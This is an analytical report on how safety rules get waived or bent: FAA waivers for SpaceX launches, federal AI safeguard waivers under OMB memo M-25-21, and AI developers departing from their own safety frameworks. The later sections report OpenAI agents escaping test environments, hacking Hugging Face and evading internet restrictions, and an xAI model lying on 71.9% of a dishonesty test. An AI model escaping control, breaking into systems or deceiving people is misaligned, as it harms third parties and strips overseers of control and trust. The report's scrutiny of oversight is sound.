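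The FAA still sometimes withholds permission to fly. In May 2025 it held Starship's ninth flight while it reviewed the failure of the eighth, according to Ex Terra JSC's *FAA Approves Starship License Modifications*. But ProPublica reported that neither the FAA nor the Transportation Secretary sought to suspend or revoke the license after three of Starship's five flights in 2025 ended in explosions. An explosion isn't a license violation, so this doesn't show how the FAA would respond if SpaceX ignored another refusal.

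### Whether slow reviews were to blame

SpaceX blamed the FAA, saying the agency "lacks the resources to timely review licensing materials", according to The Washington Times (2024). If an agency takes months to approve harmless changes, operators may come to see its approval as paperwork rather than a safety check.

The FAA answered SpaceX's request within about an hour, so slow review doesn't explain why the company launched SN8 without a waiver. SpaceX objected to the modeling software, which it said it had complained about before without result. The company and the FAA could have settled that dispute before launch day, when it became an argument over whether to stop a countdown.

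The complaint about slow reviews fits the new control room better. The FAA approved it 110 days after the first request, without asking for more information, according to Payload. But SpaceX had applied only 47 days before the launch. At the time, the FAA took 151 days on average to decide on new licenses and had a legal limit of 180. A slow review also doesn't explain why SpaceX skipped the poll of its team's readiness two hours before liftoff, because it could have kept holding the poll until the FAA agreed to drop the requirement.

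SpaceX gave the FAA nine days to review the propellant farm. The company asked why the agency could find the farm safe enough for astronauts in August but not for a satellite in July. The later waiver suggests that the risk was low. The FAA granted it 32 days after SpaceX's request, which is fairly quick for a review of a rocket fuel storage site.

In 2024, SpaceX was also late in asking the FAA to raise Starship's risk limit to 0.0002 expected casualties on near-orbital flights, with no more than half of that from either launch or reentry. According to the FAA's *Waiver of Launch Collective Risk Limit for a Near-Orbital Trajectory*, the company also asked to be excused from the 60-day notice. Some of the time pressure therefore came from SpaceX's own schedule.

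Even so, the FAA gave SpaceX a less useful answer in 2023 than in 2020. For SN8, it ruled that the company had not shown the flight to be safe enough. In 2023 it said only that it would not finish in time, an answer that is easier to dismiss for an operator that thinks its change is harmless. Tom Marotta, a launch executive who used to work at the FAA, told Payload that operators need decisions sooner, whether yes or no.

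Recent licensing changes may not solve this. The newer Part 450 rules are meant to give operators more freedom in how they meet safety goals. Payload reported in 2024 that every launch vehicle would have to move to them by March 2026, but applicants were already complaining that the FAA took too long to give definitive answers under them. In May 2025 the FAA raised the number of Starship launches it allows in Texas from five a year to 25. More launches will probably mean more late changes for the agency to review.

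### What SpaceX's requests put on record

The FAA knew about SN8's violation before the rocket left the ground, whereas the steel foundry that supplied the Navy hid its failed tests for three decades. Because SpaceX had requested a waiver, the FAA could show when the company asked, when it learned of the refusal and what it did next. SpaceX then had to explain who had restarted the countdown and why. The FAA's case over the 2023 launches also rests on the dates of SpaceX's requests.

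The FAA confirmed the SN8 violation only after The Verge reported it in January 2021, and the details became public in June because someone leaked the letters.

Asking for permission also made SpaceX easier to punish. An operator that moved its control room without telling anyone might have escaped a fine. If the FAA mostly catches companies that ask first, others have a reason to stop asking, unless the FAA also inspects for unreported changes and penalizes hiding them more heavily.

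## Waivers from the US government's own AI safeguards

When a US government agency wants a waiver from the rules on its own use of artificial intelligence, one of its own officials decides, whereas SpaceX had to ask an outside regulator for permission to exceed a safety limit. The rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend money and run their programs. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), also known as memorandum M-25-21, told agencies to adopt AI faster but required them, by 3 April 2026, to put safeguards on the uses most likely to harm people.

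### Which systems need safeguards

An AI use is "high-impact" if the system's output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects things such as people's rights, health and safety, or critical infrastructure. A use can qualify even if a person checks the output. OMB presumes that 15 categories are high-impact, including medical diagnosis, the identification of criminal suspects and decisions about who can receive federal benefits. If an official thinks a use in one of these categories doesn't meet the definition, they can explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. The agency then doesn't have to apply the safeguards unless the chief AI officer overrules the official.

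The safeguards are seven minimum practices. Before deploying a high-impact system, the agency must test it and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it, train the staff who operate it, provide suitable human oversight and let affected people appeal. It must also give users and the public a way to comment. If a high-impact use doesn't meet these requirements, the agency must safely stop using the AI.

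The rules don't cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies don't have to follow the minimum practices. Small, short pilot programs are exempt if the chief AI officer has certified them, though agencies must still apply the practices where they can.

### Who can waive a safeguard

Only the chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice, in coordination with other officials, and may not delegate the decision. The waiver must apply to a specific system and be based on a written risk assessment of that system in its setting. OMB allows a waiver only if meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

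Suppose an agency that uses AI to spot wildfires in satellite images replaces the model in the middle of fire season, and testing the new one properly would take the system offline for six weeks. The chief AI officer could waive the test on the first ground, because missing six weeks of fires might be more dangerous than relying on an untested model. The second ground is looser, because nobody outside the agency defines "critical" or "unacceptable" in advance.

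The chief AI officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, with its scope, justification and supporting evidence. The agency must track its waivers centrally, reassess a waiver if the system or its setting changes significantly, and certify each year that every waiver is still valid. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) told agencies to publish a summary of each active waiver by 3 April 2026. An agency that has to keep an AI use secret must still publish how many uses have waivers and how many requirements it has waived for each.

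This procedure has most of the eight parts of a complete waiver procedure, and its publication rule is stricter than the Navy's or NASA's. But it doesn't require compensating measures or an end date. In the wildfire example, the agency could run the untested model without asking anyone to check its output against reports from the ground. The annual certification is a reason to review the waiver, but the same officer can renew it indefinitely.

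The approving authority isn't very independent either. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates", so the person who decides whether a system can run without a safeguard is also supposed to get the agency to use more AI. Under the Air Force's tiers, only the outside authority that imposed a requirement can waive it. OMB, by contrast, wrote the minimum practices but learns of a waiver only after the agency has granted it.

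Agencies can add the missing parts themselves. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) manages the federal civil service, and its *AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) requires a program office that wants a waiver to apply to a board. The request includes proposed mitigations and, where applicable, a timeline for full compliance. OPM's director chairs the board, whose members include the agency's top lawyer and senior privacy official. The board can refuse the request or attach conditions. However, the plan lets an office cite "technical or operational constraints", which could cover almost anything, and doesn't repeat OMB's two grounds for a waiver.

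### What changed from the 2024 rules

M-25-21 replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and kept its waiver clause almost word for word. Chief AI officers were already expected to promote AI within their agencies under the 2024 memorandum, so their conflict of interest isn't new. M-25-21 made larger changes to the other ways an agency could avoid a safeguard.

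| | 2024 memorandum | 2025 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that need safeguards | "Safety-impacting" or "rights-impacting" | "High-impact" |
| Who can decide that a presumed use doesn't qualify | The chief AI officer, after a documented risk assessment | An appropriate agency official, in writing |
| When OMB hears of that decision | Within 30 days | On request, or through regular reporting |
| Extra time to comply | Up to one year, if OMB agreed | None beyond the original 365 days |
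| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt under conditions |
| Waivers | Chief AI officer, on two grounds | The same |

An agency can now avoid the safeguards more easily by classifying a system as not high-impact than by asking for a waiver. A waiver needs a risk assessment and the chief AI officer's personal decision, and it usually covers one or two of the seven practices. A less senior official can classify a system as not high-impact, which exempts it from all seven.

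The extensions that OMB dropped were closer to a complete exception procedure than the waivers it kept. To get an extension, an agency had to tell OMB how it was reducing the risk in the meantime and how it would eventually comply. An office outside the agency decided whether to grant the extension, which could not be renewed. These extensions were only a transitional measure for the December 2024 deadline, but similar ones would have suited the agencies that weren't ready in April 2026.

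The 2025 memorandum also has fewer requirements to waive. In 2024 agencies had to tell people when AI had contributed to an adverse decision about them, and let them choose a human alternative where practicable. The seven minimum practices now include neither requirement, so an agency doesn't need a waiver to skip them.

### The Los Alamos waiver

Nobody appears to have published a government-wide total of waivers since the deadline. Reporters contacted 28 agencies in April 2026 for FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Most agencies didn't mention waivers in their lists of AI uses, and a few mentioned them as an option but hadn't used one. The article calls the Department of Energy "one of the only agencies" with a waiver in use, and describes no other waivers.

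The waiver covers a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from earlier work. The department's chief AI officer waived the requirement for an independent review and, according to the entry, reported this to OMB. But the department lists the tool as not high-impact, so it didn't need the review or the waiver. Perhaps the department reclassified the tool after granting the waiver, or perhaps the laboratory was being careful. The department did not answer FedScoop's questions.

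NASA's updated list shows that the independent review of its one high-impact use is incomplete and that the monitoring procedures are still in progress, though a spokesperson told FedScoop that the system had the proper guardrails in place. If the system was in use, NASA had to carry out that review. The Energy Department, by contrast, formally waived a review that it apparently didn't have to carry out.

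### Why there are so few waivers

Some agencies may need few waivers because they complied. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which has almost half of the government's high-impact uses, filled in every compliance field for the 90 it had deployed. It also took four uses out of deployment and retired some of them. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended any use that didn't comply. OMB wanted agencies to stop systems that don't meet the rules, and doing so removes the need for a waiver.

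It would still be surprising for a large agency to need none. Ninety systems with seven practices each make 630 requirements. If each had only a 1% chance of being impracticable, independently of the others, the agency should expect about six waivers. The chance of needing none would be

0.99^630 ≈ 0.002,

or about one in 500.

However, the requirements are more flexible than this calculation assumes. OMB asks for appeals "when appropriate", a fail-safe "when practicable" and human review of the system's performance "where feasible". An agency can decide that a practice isn't appropriate and skip it without a waiver. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent register built from OMB's published data, counts 34 high-impact uses for which agencies called an appeal process not applicable. Some of these answers are probably right, since an agency can't offer an appeal that the law rules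 out. But they have much the same effect as a waiver, without a risk assessment or the chief AI officer's signature.

The way agencies classify their AI uses also explains part of the shortage. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, agencies reported 445 high-impact uses for 2025. They reported another 110 that OMB presumed to be high-impact but that they decided were not. For many of these, they claimed that the AI was not a "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who studies government AI at the Brookings Institution, called that definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, said the phrase might confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She thought it would be easier to ask whether the AI was part of the decision-making process at all.

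Most agencies do not seem to have reclassified their systems wholesale between 2024 and 2025. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years' lists. Of the matched uses that agencies marked in 2024 as affecting rights or safety, 175 kept an equivalent label in 2025 and 32 lost it. Eight other uses gained one. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, and agencies gave the "principal basis" reason for more than half of the 32. The comparison can't include uses whose names changed between the lists.

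The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is the hardest case to explain. It reported nearly 450 AI uses and classed two as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* Veterans Affairs classed 59% of its uses as high-impact. One of the systems HHS reclassified uses Palantir software to extract information about the parents of children separated from their families at the border. HHS listed it as safety-impacting in 2024, but now says that it only pulls facts from notices and isn't a principal basis for any decision.

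That could be true if caseworkers read the original notice before acting. If they rely on the extracted facts, a mistake in those facts could affect a child's case even though a person formally makes the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, complained to FedScoop that the department's two-sentence justification was too short to show whether it had interpreted the definition faithfully or opportunistically.

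The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security, which together had 169 of the 445 high-impact uses (38%), had posted no updated lists when FedScoop checked in April. Homeland Security was in a partial government shutdown at the time. One of its uses is Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from photographs that agents take of them. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards, though its data may not include updates that agencies made around the deadline. A blank field doesn't prove that an agency skipped the safeguard, but an agency that skipped one, kept the system running and granted no waiver would be silently noncompliant.

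Anex-Ries expected waivers to become more common as agencies refined their approach, and told FedScoop that they could show "how risk management implementation is really going". As with the shuttle's waivers after Challenger, an increase could reflect better recording rather than greater danger.

### What data would separate the explanations

For every deployed high-impact system, the most useful record would show whether the agency had met, waived or failed to meet each practice, or decided that it didn't apply. The current fields nearly do this for most practices, but agencies leave too many blank. OMB already receives every waiver report, so it could publish a total and check it against the gaps, which would make it easier to find systems with a gap, no waiver and no shutdown date.

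Someone outside the agency would also have to test the classifications. An inspector could pick 20 of the 110 reclassified uses at random and watch what staff did with the AI's output. If a quarter of the reclassifications were wrong, the chance of finding no mistakes in the sample would be below 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. For the border system, the inspector could count how often caseworkers opened the original notice and how often they corrected the extracted facts.

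Checking claims of full compliance would take a different kind of audit, closer to the Navy's practice of tracing individual submarine parts. An agency that ticks "yes" for testing should be able to produce the test, its date and its results. It would also help to know how many waivers program offices requested and how many the chief AI officers refused, because the published summaries cover only granted waivers.

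### Waiving review of autonomous weapons

For national security systems, OMB refers agencies to other policies, including Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The directive requires senior officials to review and approve certain weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, once before formal development and again before the military fields them. Under the January 2023 edition, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this senior review in cases of "urgent military need", but the weapon must still undergo a legal review.

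The approving authority is much more senior than a chief AI officer, and a program manager who wants to field a weapon quickly can't grant the waiver. The legal review is also required however urgent the need, whereas an agency's chief AI officer can in principle waive any of OMB's seven practices. But the legal review only covers whether a weapon can be used lawfully. The senior review also covers whether it will work as expected and whether its operators can stop it, which are the questions people are most likely to skip when rushed.

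The clause doesn't set an end date for waivers or require compensating measures. If the military fielded a weapon under a waiver during a crisis, it could keep using the weapon afterwards without ever holding the review. A better clause would require the review within, say, six months of fielding, and limit where commanders could use the weapon until then.

The clause doesn't provide for publishing waivers either. The military has a good reason not to announce that it has rushed a particular weapon into service, but that reason doesn't apply to the number of waivers. OMB's rule for secret uses, under which an agency withholds the details but publishes the count, would work here too.

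## How AI developers have departed from their own safety frameworks

A federal agency that waives an AI safeguard must name the safeguard, give a reason and report the waiver to the White House budget office. AI companies write their own safety frameworks, and for most of those rules they have no similar office to report to. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have each released or tested models in ways that conflicted, or seemed to conflict, with a published framework. No one appears to have asked for a formal exception beforehand in any of these cases.

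The companies departed from their rules in other ways. A company can breach a rule without reporting it (a silent departure), report the breach afterwards, deny any breach because it reads the rule more narrowly than its critics do (a reinterpretation), or change the rule so that its conduct complies.

| Episode | Rule | What the company did | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Test models every three months, among other requirements | Finished one set of tests three days late and fell short in three other ways | Disclosure afterwards, then changes to the rules |
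| Anthropic, May 2025 | Protect models from theft, including by most insiders | Excluded more insiders from the requirement | Change of the rule |
| xAI, August 2025 | Release a model only if it lies on less than half of a test | Released a model that lied on 71.9% | Disclosure, in the model's documentation |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Extra safeguards for models with high cyber capability | Released such a model without some of them | Reinterpretation |
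| OpenAI, July to November 2026 | Safeguards during development for "Critical" models, and internal policies on testing | Lost control of agents during tests | Disputed |

Outsiders learn of silent departures only through leaks or when something goes wrong, so a list like this will include few of them even if they are common.

### Anthropic's late tests

Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to test its models for dangerous abilities every three months and after each fourfold increase in effective compute. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better training methods.

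When Anthropic published the second version of its safety policy on 15 October 2024, it disclosed four ways it had fallen short of the first. It had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced the tasks specified for testing a model's autonomy without first updating the policy, although on one reading the policy required that update. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. The tests in one area of risk weren't designed to show that the model had the required safety margin. The list is on the web page where the company logs changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026).

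The three-day delay mattered least. It lengthened the interval by about 3%, and Anthropic said its teams used the time to improve the tests.

The missing techniques could have mattered more. One of them, called best-of-N, lets a model attempt a task several times and keeps the best answer. Suppose that a model succeeds at a dangerous task on 10% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is

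1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65.

Testers who allowed only one attempt would usually see the model fail, even though a criminal who kept trying and could recognize a good answer would usually get one. Anthropic said that an internal report had disclosed these limitations and that it thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low.

Anthropic's safety margin was meant to cover the time between tests. A model that passed was supposed to be far enough below the danger threshold that training with six times as much effective compute would not take it across. The next test was due at four times, so Anthropic would test the model again before it crossed the threshold. But in one area Anthropic couldn't show that a model had this margin, because it had no reliable way to predict how quickly abilities would grow, so it relied on observation and rough forecasts instead.

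Anthropic responded to three of the four shortfalls by changing the policy's text. It extended the testing interval to six months, clarified the passage about autonomy tasks, and added a note about the safety margin. For the fourth, the missing techniques, it changed its practice and began tracking the gaps. One lesson it drew was that its policies needed more flexibility.

Doubling the interval from three months to six is a large response to a three-day delay, though six months may well be better if rushing makes the tests worse. A one-time extension would have covered the delay and kept the three-month rule for the next set of tests. NASA made a similar change when it relaxed its shuttle engine rules after turbine blades cracked.

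Anthropic also judged for itself that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk, and no outsider can tell whether its review found every breach. In March 2026 it published an updated policy for employees reporting possible violations. Employees can now also ask informally whether something might be a violation, which should make it easier to raise small problems early.

### A security requirement narrowed before a release

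Anthropic's framework requires stronger protection for more dangerous models. One level, the ASL-3 Security Standard, aims to stop most attackers from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make it up. A footnote lists the attackers the standard doesn't cover.

Until May 2025, the footnote explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a government, willingly or under pressure. On 14 May, Anthropic amended it to exclude both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. The standard therefore no longer covered skilled employees acting alone, or employees recruited by a government who weren't especially skilled. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protections.

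Anthropic called the revision minor, logged it publicly, and posted a marked-up copy of the policy. The reason for the timing is unclear. Anthropic may have noticed, while preparing for the release, that the old footnote had never described the protection it meant to build. Or it may have realized that it couldn't meet the standard as written, and changed the standard to avoid delaying the model.

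The new footnote doesn't show which explanation is right, because a company that changes a rule doesn't have to disclose whether it was meeting the old one. To request a deviation, Anthropic would have had to disclose this. It would have identified the insiders against whom protection was inadequate, explained why, and proposed a date for fixing the problem. Employees and customers would then have known that the gap existed and that Anthropic regarded it as temporary. Because Anthropic changed the rule instead, it no longer had a gap to close.

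The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but because this permits a pause without requiring one, the company would not break its policy by continuing development.

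Some revisions loosened the rules, but version 3.2 added oversight. It gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, the power to request an outside review of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. By the end of May 2026, Anthropic had published eight versions of its safety framework in less than three years, four of them since February. Anyone checking whether it complied on a particular date must first work out which version applied.

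### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI included a numerical limit in the framework it published in August 2025. It used a test called MASK, which first asks a model neutral questions to find out what it believes. The test then gives the model a reason to lie and checks whether its answer contradicts that belief. xAI's rule was to deploy a model only if it lied less than half the time.

Later that month the company released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model. Its model card, which describes the model and its test results, reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9%.

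Bad luck on the test can't explain the result. Even if MASK had only 200 questions and the model's true rate was exactly 50%, chance would typically move the score by about

√(0.25 / 200) ≈ 0.035,

or 3.5 percentage points. The model missed the limit by 21.9 points, more than six times as much.

A better defense would be that programmers rarely put a coding model in the situations MASK creates, so the score may overstate the danger. But a coding model can deceive its users in other ways, for example by claiming that a program passed its tests when it didn't. And xAI had set the limit for deploying models in general. If it thought the limit was unsuitable for coding models, it could have exempted them before the release and given a reason that others could examine.

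xAI published the score, so this departure wasn't silent. Anyone who had read the framework could compare the score with the limit, while the Navy could make no such comparison with the steel foundry's invented results. But the score doesn't show who accepted the excess, why, or whether the next coding model may also exceed the limit. A recorded exception would have included this information. The limit was also generous, since a model that lied 49% of the time would have passed.

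### California makes the frameworks enforceable

When xAI released the model and Anthropic changed its footnote, no US law specifically required AI developers to follow their frameworks. California's SB 53 has required this since January 2026. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) describes SB 53 as the first US law to regulate developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

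The law's main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must write, publish and comply with a framework that explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

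When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report summarizing its assessment of these risks. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about the risks or its compliance with the framework. A good-faith statement isn't a violation if it was reasonable in the circumstances.

Under SB 53, a company has to review its framework at least once a year and can change it whenever it likes. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Nobody outside the company has to approve the change, and the law doesn't prohibit changes just before a release. If SB 53 had applied to Anthropic's footnote and the change had counted as material, Anthropic could have waited until 22 days after releasing Claude Opus 4 to explain it.

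Companies must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Losing control of a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behavior and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A company could therefore lose control of an agent many times without having to report it.

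Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation, depending on severity. According to Jenner & Block's alert, the attorney general plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" for this kind of work.

The law discourages silent departures, because a company that breaks its framework now risks a fine, and a second one if it falsely claims to have complied. It does less to discourage companies from changing their rules. It also gives them a reason to write vague frameworks, since an attorney general can enforce a 50% limit on a named test much more easily than a promise to take honesty seriously. Unwritten requirements had given the shuttle program a similar way to avoid its obligations.

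### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed wording

A watchdog group soon accused OpenAI of breaking the new law. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it was the first model OpenAI placed in the "high" category for cybersecurity risk, meaning it might enable significant cyberattacks.

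OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires extra safeguards for some models at this level. They are meant to protect against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, for example by deceiving users or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI answered that the safeguards weren't required. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said a model needs the safeguards only if it combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had already given this reading in the safety report it published with the model. The company also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had completed OpenAI's full testing process without demonstrating long-range autonomy, and that OpenAI's internal safety advisers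 agreed.

The two readings differ in how much they depend on tests of autonomy. If high cyber risk is enough to require the safeguards, OpenAI doesn't need to know how autonomous the model is. If long-range autonomy is also necessary, OpenAI has to measure it, and the company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to do so. It relied on substitute tests and expert judgment instead. If these missed long-range autonomy in one in five of the high-cyber-risk models that have it, those models would be released without the safeguards under OpenAI's reading, but not under the Midas Project's.

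The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI couldn't rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for completing tasks independently. This is a reasonable cause for doubt, but leading a benchmark doesn't prove that a model can work alone for the length of time the framework was meant to address.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. He accused OpenAI of claiming ambiguity to avoid admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

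OpenAI could easily have updated its framework. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a very low floor, because a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed. That makes a deliberate breach less likely, since OpenAI had little to gain from breaking a rule it could have rewritten a day earlier. But OpenAI also didn't use this easy way to resolve the ambiguity. Explaining the framework in one model's safety report leaves the framework itself unclear for the next model.

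Anthropic faced similar uncertainty that month and handled it differently, at least at first. Its policy required a written case about the danger of misaligned models once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out required judgments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

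Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy. In April it also clarified the research threshold, which had confused readers. The threshold could have meant AI that doubled researchers' productivity or AI that doubled the overall rate of progress, and Anthropic chose the second. This is probably harder to reach, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power. Anthropic said the clarification didn't significantly change the policy. Like OpenAI, it had resolved an ambiguity in its own rule by itself, but it changed the rule's text, separately from any decision about a particular model.

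The attorney general's office wouldn't tell Nolan whether it was investigating GPT-5.3-Codex. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public by mid-November 2026, so no court has said how much leeway a company has in interpreting its own framework. The exception for good-faith statements could help OpenAI if the state accused it of misleading the public. But the exception covers only what a company says, so it wouldn't obviously help against a charge of failing to follow the framework.

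### When OpenAI reached the "Critical" level

A more serious dispute concerns "Critical", the highest category in OpenAI's framework. The 2025 version requires safeguards before release for a model at the "High" level, and during development as well for a Critical model. OpenAI promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, so when a model reaches that level matters even if nobody outside the company can use it.

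In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is disputed whether one of OpenAI's internal models had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity by then.

Under the 2025 framework, a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI said that its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. The attack looks a lot like the second description because no human had directed it. But one successful break-in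 doesn't show that a model could defeat many well-defended systems, and stolen credentials make any target easier to enter.

OpenAI said on 7 August that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September, it classified Astra as Critical, the first of its models to receive that rating.

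If OpenAI's models crossed the threshold only around the time of these announcements, the company applied its rule roughly on time. If one of them had crossed it by July, OpenAI was probably developing that model without the required safeguards and had told nobody, which would be a silent departure, though perhaps not a knowing one. The framework can't prevent this if the strict rules start only when the company is sure a model has crossed the threshold, because the dangerous period is while it is still finding out. Much of the dispute would be removed if the company decided in advance that the rules apply as soon as it can't rule out that a model has crossed the threshold.

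On 18 August, OpenAI also announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, after another agent got around restrictions on internet access, OpenAI said it would pause most other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools. These pauses didn't depart from the framework, and a promise to halt development for a Critical model would have required something similar. They show that OpenAI was able to stop work, though it decided for itself when to stop and when to resume.

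In August, Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules. The summer had exposed weaknesses in them, and the company announced its plan openly. But new rules can't show whether OpenAI followed the old ones, so anyone judging its conduct in July should use the Critical threshold that applied then, even if OpenAI later moves it. SB 53 will require the company to justify any material change, but allows it to do so up to 30 days after making the change.

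### What California alleges and how OpenAI answers

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls it the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges unfair competition, which in California covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance, which concerns harm to a whole community.

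The introduction to the California Attorney General's complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but doesn't identify those policies or mention the Preparedness Framework or SB 53. The state considers OpenAI's public assurances misleading, including that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards during training and experiments, and missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped.

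The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The figure counts cases the company itself reported, not separately confirmed cyberattacks, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Some may have been trivial, but the state says it can't tell because OpenAI withheld the details. It accuses the company of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

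OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI developer had identified. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since July, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for recognizing when agents act against its instructions. He said the company had cooperated constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to.

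Other companies have had similar problems. According to NPR, Anthropic and Meta have both said that their AI systems broke into places they shouldn't have. This supports OpenAI's claim that the problem is hard to solve, but it doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI broke its own policies or misled people about them. Pusateri's published replies don't address that allegation directly.

OpenAI has conceded part of the state's account. NPR reports that after the July attack, the company admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. This is not an admission of a breach, since researchers' opinions are not rules, but it would be strong evidence for the state if a written policy required the same monitoring.

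The later incidents are hard to classify for a similar reason. According to Reuters, AI companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months after they happened, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Some of these delays may have been silent departures that outsiders exposed. In other cases, the company may not have known that its agents had escaped, so it had nothing to report. On 16 September OpenAI published a policy for disclosing such incidents, under which it would favor transparency even when unsure that an incident was significant. Disclosures under this policy could show how much the company knew and when, if they include the dates of both the incident and its discovery.

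California may have had practical reasons to choose these two claims. SB 53 provides for fines, but the state wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI develops and tests its models and to make the company give up profits from the alleged misconduct. To prove unfair competition, the state could use any misleading statements, not only those about catastrophic risks or the framework. A breach of SB 53 could in principle also support that claim, because the unfair competition law covers unlawful practices.

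The fines could turn out to be small. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, and held both named OpenAI entities responsible, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which is less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The state could ask the court to count differently, for example by the number of people who saw a misleading statement, and the total would then be much higher. But as with SpaceX, an order that stops or slows the company's work would probably influence it more than a fine of this size.

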